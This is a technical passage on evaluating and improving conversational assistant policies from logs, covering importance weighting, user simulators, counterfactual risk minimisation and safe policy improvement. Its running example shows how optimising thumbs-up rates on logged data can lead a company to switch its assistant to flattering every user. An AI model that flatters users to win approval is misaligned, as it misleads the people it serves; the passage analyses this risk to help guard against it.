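In a conversation, each reply influences what the user writes next. Suppose a user asks about the weather in Paris, the assistant gives the weather for Paris, France, and the user complains that they meant Paris, Texas. A candidate model that first asks which Paris the user means would have received a different second message. If a developer tests the candidate on the logged complaint, the test measures how well it recovers from the logged assistant's mistake, which the candidate wouldn't have made.

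Many evaluations have this weakness. *SimulatorArena* (2025) notes that older tests gave a model a conversation written by people and graded only its next reply, and that benchmarks such as MT-Bench use user messages written in advance.

Importance weighting accounts for changes in the user's messages, provided that users respond in the same way to the same conversation whichever policy produced it. The weight of a conversation is the product of the weights of the assistant's turns. Suppose the three-style assistant has conversations of five turns. A candidate that always asks clarifying questions gives a weight of 1/0.09⁵, or about 169,000, to conversations that consist only of such questions, which make up about six in a million logged conversations. A candidate that asks one question in the first turn and then replies directly gives a weight of only about 17 to conversations that follow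 that pattern. A log can therefore be enough to evaluate small changes to a conversation even when it provides almost no information about large ones.

In *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid multiplying weights. Their method, ENIGMA, directly estimates how much more often the candidate would reach a given point in a conversation than the logging policies did, so it needs no propensities. In tests with flight booking and small talk, its estimates agreed better with human ratings than those of earlier automatic methods. However, each point includes the whole conversation so far, so the true ratio is still a product over turns. ENIGMA can estimate this ratio only by using a pretrained language model to treat similar conversations alike, and Jiang and colleagues note that no such method can be accurate when the ratios are very large.

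### Simulated conversations

Another approach is to train a model of the user and let the candidate talk to it. This is a version of the direct method, since it replaces missing reactions with predictions. Jiang and colleagues warn that errors accumulate, because each simulated message depends on the earlier ones.

Developers often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as someone who becomes frustrated. They commonly label each logged conversation after it has ended and train a simulator to write messages that fit the label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this introduces look-ahead bias, because the label depends on what the old assistant did later in the conversation.

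In their example, a shopping assistant recommends one of two items. Users buy the first item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations ended in a purchase. A simulator trained on these labels first samples whether the user will buy, with a probability of 50%, and then simulates the user's behavior accordingly. For a new assistant that always recommends the first item, the simulated purchase rate is still 50%, although the true rate is 80%. The simulated rate is correct for the old assistant, so comparing it with the log would not reveal the problem.

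Tennenholtz and colleagues also consider the weights needed to correct the simulated messages. If the mismatch adds a variance of at least η at every turn, the variance of the weights over *T* turns is at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1. With η = 0.1, this is 0.6 after five turns and 5.7 after twenty. This growth occurs even if the simulator perfectly reproduces the labelled conversations, when the new assistant behaves differently.

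Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies. The simulator can be limited to traits that are fixed before the conversation, such as low patience. It can update the user's mood at each turn from what has happened so far, or it can take the new assistant's policy as an input. In tests on two sets of dialogues, they found that labels for whole conversations reduced the variety of simulated behaviour, while the remedies preserved it. The remedies give the developer somewhat less control. An impatient simulated user may never become frustrated if the assistant is good, so the developer can't guarantee that every conversation tests how the assistant handles frustration.

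Liu and colleagues simulate the environments of agents that search for information, shop online or carry out tasks in a virtual laboratory or household. Their method, ADWM, alternates between the agent's action and a diffusion model's prediction of what the agent would see next. The diffusion model starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a representation of the next observation. The log came from agents other than those being evaluated. When half of the evaluated agent's actions were random, the importance weights ranged over 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

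The table shows the mean and lowest rank correlation, over six test settings, between each method's ranking of agents and the ranking from real runs. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Method | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM (simulation) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalised importance weighting | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 |
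| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance weighting | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The rankings were fairly easy, however, because in five of the six settings the researchers ranked five versions of one agent that took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions at random. Two successive versions of an assistant would usually differ much less. With only five versions to rank, the correlations are also uncertain, and for one household test the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1. Liu and colleagues note that a correct ranking does not imply correct value estimates, and a company would need those to check a candidate against a minimum standard. They suggest ranking candidates offline, then comparing the best ones in a small number of live runs.

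These environments also used software in place of people. *SimulatorArena* notes that there was no benchmark for systematically testing whether simulated users are good substitutes for human ones in evaluation.

### When users choose their model

Many services let users choose between several models. Suppose a concise model satisfies 90% of users who are in a hurry and 20% of the others, while a thorough model satisfies 60% of both groups. If half of all users are in a hurry, the concise model would satisfy 55% of all users and the thorough one 60%. But if 90% of hurried users and 10% of the others choose the concise model, 83% of its logged users are satisfied. Reweighting can't correct this bias if the log doesn't record who was in a hurry.

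*The Partial Testimony of Logs* proposes combining three sources of data: a large log in which users chose their own model, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator. The simulator here imitates no users. It simply runs each model on stored requests to see what the model would reply. If *x* is a request, *a* a model and *m* a reply, the value of model *a* for request *x* is

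$$q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid x,a)}\big[r^{*}(x,m)\big]$$

where *r\**(*x*, *m*) is the average score that reply *m* to request *x* receives in the experiment. The proof has four steps:

1. In the experiment, chance decides which model a user gets, so hidden traits such as being in a hurry can't influence the choice. If those traits also don't affect what the model writes, they are unrelated to the reply that a user with a given request sees. The average score is then a fair measure of that reply.
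2. If users would judge the same reply in the same way after deployment, this score still applies there.
3. If the simulator reproduces the replies that a model would really give, and the experiment includes replies like them, averaging their scores gives the model's value for that request.
4. If the requests in the experiment are representative, averaging over them gives the model's overall value.

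The proof doesn't use the log, so users' choices can't bias the result. Random assignment alone is enough to find the average value of each model in the experiment. The simulator makes the evaluation more efficient, because a score given to one model's reply can help to evaluate every model that would write something similar. The log can reduce the remaining error, for example by helping to train the model that predicts scores.

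The second half of step 1 limits the method to single replies from a model that has no information about the user beyond the recorded request. That assumption fails in longer conversations, where a user's hidden traits influence their later messages and therefore the model's replies. It also fails for an assistant with a memory of the user, unless the log stores that memory.

The paper tests several ways of using the log, with data from summaries that 20 language models wrote of 48 news articles. A language model scored the summaries, and the researchers used these scores to build artificial logs and experiments with four types of users, each with different priorities. The table shows the average loss from recommending a model other than the best one for each article, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

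| Records in log / experiment | Log only | Experiment only | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 / 20 | 0.0128 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 / 200 | 0.0128 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 / 20 | 0.0123 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 / 200 | 0.0123 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

Adding the log helped with 20 randomised scores, but with 200 the experiment alone did slightly better. The log alone did nearly as well as the pooled data throughout, so users' choices seem to have caused little bias, and the test is weak evidence of how well the design corrects such bias. The differences are also small. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, yet its loss with 20 scores fell from 0.0170 to 0.0140 when the log grew, presumably by chance.

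Doubly robust estimation often increased the error. When the researchers estimated each model's overall value from the experiment alone, adding the doubly robust correction raised the typical error from 0.084 to 0.161. The experiments had between 100 and 800 randomised scores, divided among the models, so each correction depended on few records.

A second test used software patches written by coding agents. One method learned from the log how to describe each patch briefly, using features such as its size, and then learned from the experiment how that description relates to the reward. When the reward depended only on such features, this method's loss was 0.004 lower than the better of two methods that also trained on the log's scores. When the reward gave full weight to whether the patch fixed the problem, its loss was about 0.04 higher, because the description left out most of what now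 determined the reward. The paper advises companies to confirm any choice between models with a live randomised trial.

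## Counterfactual risk minimisation: penalising what the log cannot support

A search for the policy with the highest estimated value tends to find one whose value is overestimated. Counterfactual risk minimisation (CRM), which Swaminathan and Joachims introduced in 2015, lowers each policy's estimate by a penalty that grows with the estimate's uncertainty.

### Why the highest estimate is often a lucky one

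Suppose the assistant had 20 rare styles instead of one, each with a true thumbs-up rate of 5%, and the log contained 100 replies in each. Each style would have about a 13% chance of getting eight or more thumbs-up, as flattery did in the three-style log, and the chance that at least one of the 20 would do so is about 94%. An analyst who picked the style with the highest estimate would therefore usually expect a rate of 8% or more and get 5%.

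This hardly ever happens with common styles, because 9,000 direct replies with a true rate of 5% would practically never show a rate of 8%. The search therefore favours actions that the old policy rarely tried. In *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025) point out that a bad policy can score highest simply because its estimate varies so much.

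A search keeps overestimated candidates and discards underestimated ones. This answers an objection to penalising uncertainty that Maurer and Pontil (2009) raise in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, that an uncertain estimate may be too low just as easily as too high. They also show that if some best candidate has no variance, the loss from choosing with a penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. They give a case of this kind where the loss from choosing by the average alone shrinks no faster than 1/√*n*.

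### From a bound to an objective

CRM uses losses, so lower is better. Let the loss ℓ be minus the recorded reward, which makes a thumbs-up −1 and everything else 0. For a candidate π, each record contributes its clipped, weighted loss

$$u_i=\ell_i\min\{M,w_i\}$$

with mean *ū*(π) and sample variance Var(*u*). Swaminathan and Joachims prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in a set chosen in advance satisfies

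$$R(\pi)\;\le\;\bar u(\pi)+\sqrt{\frac{18\,\mathrm{Var}(u)\,Q}{n}}+\frac{15\,M\,Q}{n-1},\qquad Q=\ln\frac{10\,\mathcal N}{\delta}$$

Here *R*(π) is the expected loss, which is the negative of the value, and 𝒩 is the covering number, roughly the number of policies in the set that behave noticeably differently on a log. The true loss is at most the estimated loss plus a term for the noise in this policy's estimate and a term that depends on the size of the set and the largest permitted weight. Because the bound holds for all the policies at once, it also holds for whichever one the search picks.

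The proof starts from the fact that clipping can only raise a negative loss, so the clipped expected loss is at least as high as the true one. Dividing each *uᵢ* by *M* and adding 1 gives a number between 0 and 1. Maurer and Pontil's inequality then uses the sample variance of these numbers to limit how far their average can be from its expected value. Multiplying by *M* gives the bound.

The last term is the same for every policy in the set, so it doesn't affect which policy has the lowest bound. Dropping it and writing λ for √(18*Q*) gives the CRM objective:

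$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\Big\{\bar u(\pi)+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{n}}\Big\}$$

The square root is the standard error of the estimate. Minimising an upper bound on the loss is the same as maximising a lower confidence bound on the value, a principle called pessimism. According to Ryu and colleagues, the result then depends mainly on how much the estimate for the best policy varies. Poorly covered policies elsewhere in the set do little harm.

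### Choosing among four policies

Suppose the company chooses between the logging policy and always using one style. With *M* = 100, clipping changes nothing, and the objective takes these values:

| Candidate | Standard error | λ = 0 | λ = 1.2 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.0023 | −0.0500 | −0.0472 | −0.0454 |
| Always B | 0.0081 | −0.0600 | −0.0502 | −0.0437 |
| Always C | 0.0283 | −0.0800 | −0.0461 | −0.0235 |
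| Logging policy | 0.0022 | −0.0512 | −0.0486 | −0.0468 |

With λ = 0, the company switches to flattery. With λ = 1.2, it always asks clarifying questions, and with λ = 2, it keeps the logging policy. The decision changes at about λ = 0.99 and λ = 1.48, so a fairly small difference in λ can reverse it.

The penalty protects only against chance error. If the old assistant had flattered half of its users and 8% of those users had clicked, the standard error for "always C" would be 0.004, and the method would select flattery at all three settings.

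### Why the loss must lie between −1 and 0

If the loss is defined as 1 minus the reward, so that a thumbs-up has a loss of 0 and anything else has a loss of 1, a policy can get the lowest possible estimated loss by avoiding every logged reply. Suppose a flexible model gives each user in the log a different style from the one that user received. All its importance weights are 0, so its estimated loss and standard error are both 0. Its true loss would be at least 0.92, because no style gets more than 8% thumbs-up.

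With losses between −1 and 0, the same policy also scores 0, but this is now the worst possible score. The scaling thus makes the method cautious about actions that never occur in the log. The variance penalty can't do this, since an action without records adds no variance. For a loss with any other range, Swaminathan and Joachims use

$$\ell'=\frac{\ell-\ell_{\max}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

If the loss is five minus the number of stars, for example, a five-star rating becomes −1 and a one-star rating becomes 0.

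### Who sets λ, and on what evidence

In the theorem, the size of the policy set and δ determine λ. For four policies and δ = 0.05, *Q* is at most 6.7 and λ is 11. The last term of the bound is then about 1.0, as large as the range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Maurer and Pontil also give an inequality with smaller constants for a finite list of candidates. It requires a λ of 3.2, and we can replace the shared cap of 100 with each policy's own largest weight. The guaranteed thumbs-up rates are then 4.3% for the logging policy, 4.1% for "always A", 2.1% for "always B" and below zero for "always C". A company that required a guarantee would therefore keep the logging policy.

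The theorem is of little practical use for larger sets of policies. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2022) note in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* that analysts can't compute the covering number even for simple policy classes.

Swaminathan and Joachims therefore tune λ on a held-out quarter of the log. As a rule of thumb, λ should be small enough to keep the logging policy's objective negative, because otherwise a policy that avoids the logged actions would beat it. In the three-style log, this limit is 0.0512/0.0022, or about 23. They try the limit, a tenth of it, a hundredth, and so on down to a millionth. In this example, minimising the objective selects the logging policy when λ is 23 or 2.3, and "always C" when λ is 0.23 or smaller.

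Ordinary IPS on the held-back records then determines which of the two is chosen. If there are 2,500 such records, each thumbs-up for flattery adds 4 percentage points to its estimate, so two are enough to beat the logging policy. Even if flattery's true rate were only 5%, it would get at least two about 36% of the time.

Sakhi and colleagues call this strategy inconsistent. CRM penalises variance because high-variance estimates are untrustworthy, but the strategy uses such an estimate to set the size of the penalty. The tuned objective has no certificate, because the chosen λ may be far below the one in the theorem and the objective omits the term with *M*. The resulting policy can be worse than the logging policy, and Sakhi and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which variance penalisation failed to improve on the logging policy.

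### The POEM algorithm

Swaminathan and Joachims call their training algorithm POEM (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models). Its policies give each action *a* in situation *x* a score θ·φ(*x*, *a*), where φ(*x*, *a*) is a list of features and θ holds the learned weights. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its score.

The standard deviation in the objective depends on all the records together, which makes it hard to train on small batches. POEM replaces it with an upper bound that is a sum over records and equals the standard deviation at the current policy. Training works as follows:

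1. Rescale the losses to lie between −1 and 0, and start with θ = 0, which makes all actions equally likely.
2. Compute the mean *ū*₀ and standard deviation *s*₀ of the weighted losses under the current policy.
3. Go through the log in small random batches. For each record, move θ against the gradient of *uᵢ*, multiplied by

$$1+\frac{\lambda\sqrt n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{u_i-\bar u_0}{s_0}$$

4. After each pass through the log, return to step 2, and stop when the policy no longer improves.

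The multiplier reduces the influence of thumbs-up with unusually large weights. With λ = 2, a thumbs-up for flattery keeps 29% of its usual influence when the current policy is close to "always C", while a thumbs-up for a direct reply keeps 91% when the policy is close to "always A". The algorithm may stop at a local optimum.

POEM can also choose mixtures of actions. If the policy must treat all situations alike, the best mixture at λ = 2 is about 62% direct replies, 31% clarifying questions and 7% flattery. Its objective is −0.0482, slightly better than the logging policy's −0.0468. So a λ that kept the logging policy in the four-way choice would let POEM choose a mixture that flatters seven times as often as the logging policy. The mixture's estimated gain over the logging policy is 0.004 with a standard error of 0.0026, so it could easily be due to chance. CRM penalises uncertainty in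 the new policy's value, not in its gain over the logging policy.

### Propensity overfitting

With negative losses, a policy can improve its score by repeating the logged replies, good or bad, as in Lawrence and colleagues' translation logs. Suppose a model recognises every request in the three-style log and repeats the style that the old assistant happened to draw. The IPS estimate of its thumbs-up rate is

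$$\frac{450/0.90+54/0.09+8/0.01}{10{,}000}=0.19$$

This is almost four times the logging policy's rate, although repeating random choices improves nothing. The mean weight is 3 instead of 1. The variance penalty would rule this policy out only if λ exceeded about 5.

In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting. In one of their examples, the logging policy picks each of *k* replies with equal probability, and no reply has a loss below −2. When *k* is 100, a policy that memorises the log can have an estimated loss of −100 or lower.

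Their remedy, Norm-POEM, uses the self-normalised estimator and a matching estimate of its variance. Dividing 0.19 by the mean weight of 3 gives 0.063, which is at least a plausible rate. Jeunen and Gupta cite earlier work showing that self-normalisation amounts to subtracting a constant from the rewards in training too.

As with the translations, a model can still memorise only the successes. A policy that repeated the 512 replies with a thumbs-up and avoided all the others would have a self-normalised estimate of 100% and an estimated variance of zero. Its mean weight would be 0.19, so an analyst who checked the weights would notice the problem. The linear scoring rules in POEM and Norm-POEM are less able to memorise a log than a large neural network is.

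### Results on simulated logs

Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. The logging policy was a model trained on 5% of the correct labels. It drew a set of labels for each item, and the log recorded how many were wrong, but not which ones. The table shows the average number of wrong labels per test item over ten runs.

| Dataset | Possible labels | Logging policy | IPS, no penalty | POEM | Trained on correct labels |
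|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 6 | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 0.659 |
| Yeast | 14 | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 22 | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 1.189 |
| LYRL | 4 | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.222 |

These figures come from versions that process the whole log at each step. The penalty reduced errors by 22% on TMC but by only 0.3% to 3% on the other datasets, so most of the improvement over the logging policy came from IPS alone. With small random batches, the reductions ranged from 2% to 25%. When the logging policy was almost deterministic, POEM only matched the policy that always takes the logging policy's most probable action.

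In separate runs, Norm-POEM made 4% to 14% fewer errors than POEM. POEM's mean weights ranged from 1.2 to 5.4, a sign of propensity overfitting, while Norm-POEM's were between 0.82 and 0.98. The variance penalty still mattered on TMC, where the self-normalised method without it made more errors than the logging policy, but it made little difference on the other datasets.

These runs also confirmed that scaling the losses matters. With positive losses, POEM got 17.3 of the 22 labels wrong on TMC, whereas random guessing would get about 11 wrong. Its mean weight was almost zero, so it had learned to avoid the logged answers.

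The feedback in these experiments was an exact count of mistakes. Thumbs-up from real users are rarer and noisier, so a company should expect less improvement from a log of the same size.

### A Bayesian version

London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, treat a policy as a random choice among rules that each map every situation to one action. They choose a prior probability distribution over these rules before seeing the data, then learn a new distribution from the log. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory bounds the expected loss of the new policy. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution is from the prior.

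The prior can represent the logging policy, which exists before the log does. For the scoring rules in POEM, this leads to a simple objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\hat R(\theta)+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

where *R̂* is the estimated loss and θ₀ contains the logging policy's parameters. In London and Sandler's experiments, this worked about as well as the variance penalty, and better on some problems, while being simpler and faster to compute. It also beat the usual penalty, which pulls all parameters towards zero, whenever the logging policy was better than random choice.

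Their bound is too loose to serve as a certificate for the three-style log. With a propensity floor of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, its upper limit on the logging policy's expected loss is 6.1, although no loss can exceed 1. In practice, λ must again be tuned.

### Newer pessimistic bounds

Later researchers looked for bounds tight enough to minimise directly. In 2022, Sakhi and colleagues trained a policy on the whole log without having to tune λ. A company deploys the policy only if the bound guarantees a lower loss than the logging policy's, and otherwise keeps collecting data. In a survey from the same year, *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, Flynn, Reeb and colleagues found that an offline method of this kind could train neural network policies with meaningful guarantees.

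Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, reduce large weighted rewards gradually instead of clipping them. With non-negative rewards, and α > 0 fixed in advance, a single policy's value satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\ln(1+\alpha w_i r_i)}{\alpha}-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha n}$$

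The last term is the same for all candidates, so the company picks the one with the highest smoothed average. In the three-style log with α = 1/√*n* = 0.01, that is "always B" at 0.057, followed by "always C" at 0.055 and the logging policy at 0.051. But the guaranteed value of "always B" is only 0.027, so having the highest smoothed average does not guarantee an improvement.

The researchers compared the bounds on a simulated log in which the evaluated policy earned a reward about 80% of the time. With 256 records, logarithmic smoothing guaranteed 64% of the policy's true value, compared with 8% for the type of bound behind CRM. With 16,384 records, the figures were 97% and 86%. A bound for the self-normalised estimator, from *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, guaranteed nothing with 256 records and 74% with 16,384. The bounds would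 need much larger logs if users rarely gave a thumbs-up.

They also ran 110 selection tests, each choosing among the logging policy, an ideal policy and two policies trained on the log. Selecting by the plain IPS or self-normalised estimate sometimes picked a policy worse than the logging policy. The pessimistic methods never did, and logarithmic smoothing found the best policy about as often as the self-normalised estimate.

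Ryu and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing α. Their bound uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that a policy's value is higher than some number ν. If the value is ν, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The 95% lower confidence bound is the smallest ν at which the gambler's wealth on the log never exceeds 20 dollars. For the three-style log, this bound is 0.012 for "always C", 0.033 for "always B" and 0.043 for the logging policy. In tests with 48 candidate policies on three datasets, the method was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

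For training, Ryu and colleagues also propose "freezing", which ignores a record when the candidate's weighted reward for it is too large. Freezing improved on logarithmic smoothing when data was scarce.

Gouverneur (2025), in *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits*, tightens earlier bounds with a new way of choosing their parameters. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) compares several ways of reducing large weights under one pessimistic objective, and describes optimising such bounds directly as a first step towards making them practical. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) applies pessimism to measures other than the average outcome, which could include the average over the worst tenth of outcomes.

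Most of these guarantees assume a single log from one fixed policy, which is a problem for a company that updates its assistant repeatedly. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) notes that the earlier PAC-Bayes guarantee for logarithmic smoothing doesn't allow retraining on all past data when a new batch arrives, and proposes a sequential version. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) reapplies a variance penalty in every round, so that updates are more cautious where the data covers a policy poorly.

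## Safe policy improvement: certified tests and baseline bootstrapping

Counterfactual risk minimisation penalises uncertain estimates, but it can still return a policy worse than the deployed baseline. Safe policy improvement limits the probability of that outcome. A company can test a finished candidate on records kept out of the search, or build the candidate to depart from the baseline only where the log holds enough records.

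### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee has a tolerated loss ζ and a failure probability δ. If the company collected many logs and ran the same algorithm on each, at most a fraction δ of the runs would produce a policy whose value is more than ζ below the baseline's. An algorithm that always returns the baseline satisfies this condition, so researchers also measure how often an algorithm finds an improvement.

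The share of deployed updates that are harmful depends on how good the candidates are as well as on δ, so the guarantee with δ = 0.05 does not limit that share to 5%. Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidates, each on its own log, and 990 of them are slightly worse than the baseline. With no tolerated loss, about 50 of these could pass. Even if all ten good candidates passed too, over 80% of the deployed policies would be worse than the baseline.

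### Testing a candidate on held-back records

Thomas and colleagues proposed the following procedure in 2015:

1. Put a fifth of the records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate. Among policies whose predicted lower confidence bound clears the required minimum, take the one with the highest estimated value. If there are none, take the policy with the highest predicted bound.
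3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value from the test set.
4. If the bound is at least the required minimum, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the company keeps the baseline.

The test set is meant for only one candidate. If the company tested two candidates at δ = 0.05 and deployed whichever passed, the chance of a mistake could reach 10%. The risk adds up in the same way over successive updates. The original paper gave a bound of 2δ on this risk for any number of tests. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to *k*δ for *k* tests.

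Suppose the assistant's developers have 12,500 replies. They use 2,500 to choose a candidate, and the remaining 10,000 have the same counts as the three-style log. We treat the baseline's value of 0.0512 as known and require the candidate to do at least as well. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors.

| Test replies | Candidate | Estimate | Standard error | Lower bound | Result |
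|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Always B | 0.060 | 0.0081 | 0.0466 | fails |
| 10,000 | Always C | 0.080 | 0.0283 | 0.0335 | fails |
| 100,000 | Always B | 0.060 | 0.0026 | 0.0558 | passes |
| 100,000 | Always C | 0.080 | 0.0089 | 0.0653 | passes |

With 10,000 test replies, the company keeps the baseline whichever candidate it chose, but with 100,000 replies at the same rates, either candidate would pass. The search would normally choose flattery because it has the higher estimate, so the company would switch to flattering everyone, whether or not that helps users.

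If the true rates are 6% and 8%, "always B" has an even chance of passing with about 23,000 test replies and "always C" with about 26,000. Clarifying questions are nine times as common in the log as flattery, but flattery's larger gain almost makes up for its rarity.

### Which lower bound to use

The bounds in the table are approximate because they assume that the estimate is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "semi-safe" if its guarantee depends on a false but reasonable assumption of this kind.

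With so few thumbs-up for flattery, the approximation is poor, but it makes the test conservative. In a log of 10,000 replies, flattery would need at least 11 thumbs-up to pass. If its true rate were the same as the baseline's, this would happen in about 1.6% of logs rather than 5%. Each extra thumbs-up raises the standard error along with the estimate, which makes it harder for flattery to pass by chance.

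Thomas and colleagues also use a bound that doesn't assume a normal distribution. Let *uᵢ* be the weighted reward *wᵢrᵢ*, capped at some number *c*, with mean *ū* and sample variance *s*². For non-negative rewards, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\bar u-\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

The method sets aside a twentieth of the records to choose *c*. With 100,000 test replies and a cap equal to each candidate's largest weight, the bound is about 0.052 for "always B", which passes narrowly, and about 0.047 for "always C", which fails. With about 125,000 replies, "always C" would pass too. A stricter bound therefore delays the switch to flattery, but more data eventually allows it.

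A third option is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the log to approximate the distribution of the estimate. In 100,000 trials on artificial data with a few very large values, the assumption-free bound was never too high, so it was much more cautious than necessary. The bootstrap bound was too high in about 5% of trials, as intended. The bound from the normal approximation was too high in fewer than 5% of trials with small samples, and the rate approached 5% as the sample size grew.

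The researchers tried the procedure on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. With the assumption-free bound, the procedure never changed the policy with 50 recorded attempts, but found improvements with 900. When the search considered only mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, 400 attempts were enough to find improvements. With 5,000, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

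They also tested a version that repeats the procedure as data accumulates, and counted how often it approved a policy worse than the initial one. The rate was below 0.6% on Mountain Car and zero in both a small grid and a targeted advertising simulation based on a large company's data. The advertising result is weaker evidence because it comes from only ten trials per method.

### Leaving doubtful decisions to the baseline

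A few doubtful decisions can make a candidate policy fail the test, even if its other changes are improvements. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) removes such decisions before testing. Its method chooses between two actions, such as replying directly and asking a clarifying question.

The method first uses half of the training records to find the policy with the highest estimated value, along with all policies that score nearly as well. For each of these, it constructs a version that abstains wherever that policy disagrees with the best one. It then uses the other half of the records to choose among these versions, counting each abstention as the average reward of the two actions plus a small bonus that the method adds to encourage abstention. Finally, it replaces every abstention with the baseline's action.

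Suppose the near-best policies all ask a question when a request is ambiguous, but differ in how they handle long requests. The resulting policy could ask about ambiguous requests and handle long ones as the baseline does.

Sawarni and colleagues test the gain over the baseline directly, estimating both values from the same records. For "always B" in the three-style log, this lowers the standard error only from 0.0081 to 0.0077. But when a candidate abstains in most situations by following the baseline, those situations add neither value nor noise to the estimated difference between the two policies, so a real improvement is easier to detect.

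A larger bonus leads to more abstentions. The researchers try five values, from 0 to 0.2, and deploy the first policy whose gain has a lower bound above zero. Because this gives five chances to pass, each policy must pass at 99% confidence instead of 95%.

In over 2,000 simulated runs, the abstaining method approved a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. With 500 records or fewer, testing the policy with the highest estimate worked better. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method found improvements more often than that approach and two versions of Thomas and colleagues' procedure did, and its approved policies had the largest average gain. The experiments used only synthetic data, and the method would need to be extended to handle the three styles.

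### Copying the baseline where data is scarce

Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method of Laroche and colleagues, restricts the search itself. For an assistant that gives one reply per user, it works as follows:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each situation in the log.
2. If an action's count is below a threshold *N*, copy the baseline's probability for that action.
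3. In each situation, give all the remaining probability to the well-tried action with the highest average reward.

When an action affects later situations, the algorithm estimates total future reward instead. That total depends on what the policy does afterwards, so the algorithm repeats the third step until the policy stops improving.

In the three-style log, a threshold of 500 replies makes flattery the only rare style. Flattery keeps its probability of 0.01, and the other 0.99 goes to clarifying questions, which have a higher rate than direct replies. With a threshold of 1,000, clarifying questions are rare too, so direct replies keep their 0.90 and the policy doesn't change.

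| Threshold | Direct reply | Clarifying question | Flattering reply | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or lower | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.080 |
| 101 to 900 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.060 |
| Above 900 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.051 |

The outcome depends heavily on the threshold, much as it does on the size of the variance penalty in counterfactual risk minimisation. A threshold of 500 also permits a change that the deployment test would reject. Clarifying questions lead direct replies by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.8 points. If the two were equally good, a lead at least this large would occur in about 11% of logs.

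The reason for copying becomes clear when we write out the gain over the baseline π_b in one situation:

$$V(\pi)-V(\pi_b)=\sum_a\big(\pi(a)-\pi_b(a)\big)\,q(a)$$

For a copied action, the difference in probability between the two policies is zero, so its unknown average reward drops out of the comparison. Only errors about well-tried actions can therefore affect the search. SPIBB also handles missing coverage. If the baseline never flatters users in medical conversations, the new policy won't either, as long as the company counts medical conversations as a separate situation.

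### The theorem and the data it requires

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB returns a policy whose value is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|\,2^{|\mathcal X|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\hat G$$

|𝒳| is the number of situations, |𝒜| the number of actions, and *V*max the largest possible total reward. The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to an immediate one, and is 0 for single replies. *Ĝ* is the new policy's estimated gain over the baseline.

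The three-style log has one situation and three actions, and rewards are at most 1. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 5.48. At a threshold of 500, the first term is 0.59, and subtracting the estimated gain of 0.009 gives ζ = 0.58. The baseline earns only 0.0512, which is far less than ζ, so the theorem doesn't rule out any loss.

The paper also gives a condition on the counts. If every action in every situation occurs at least

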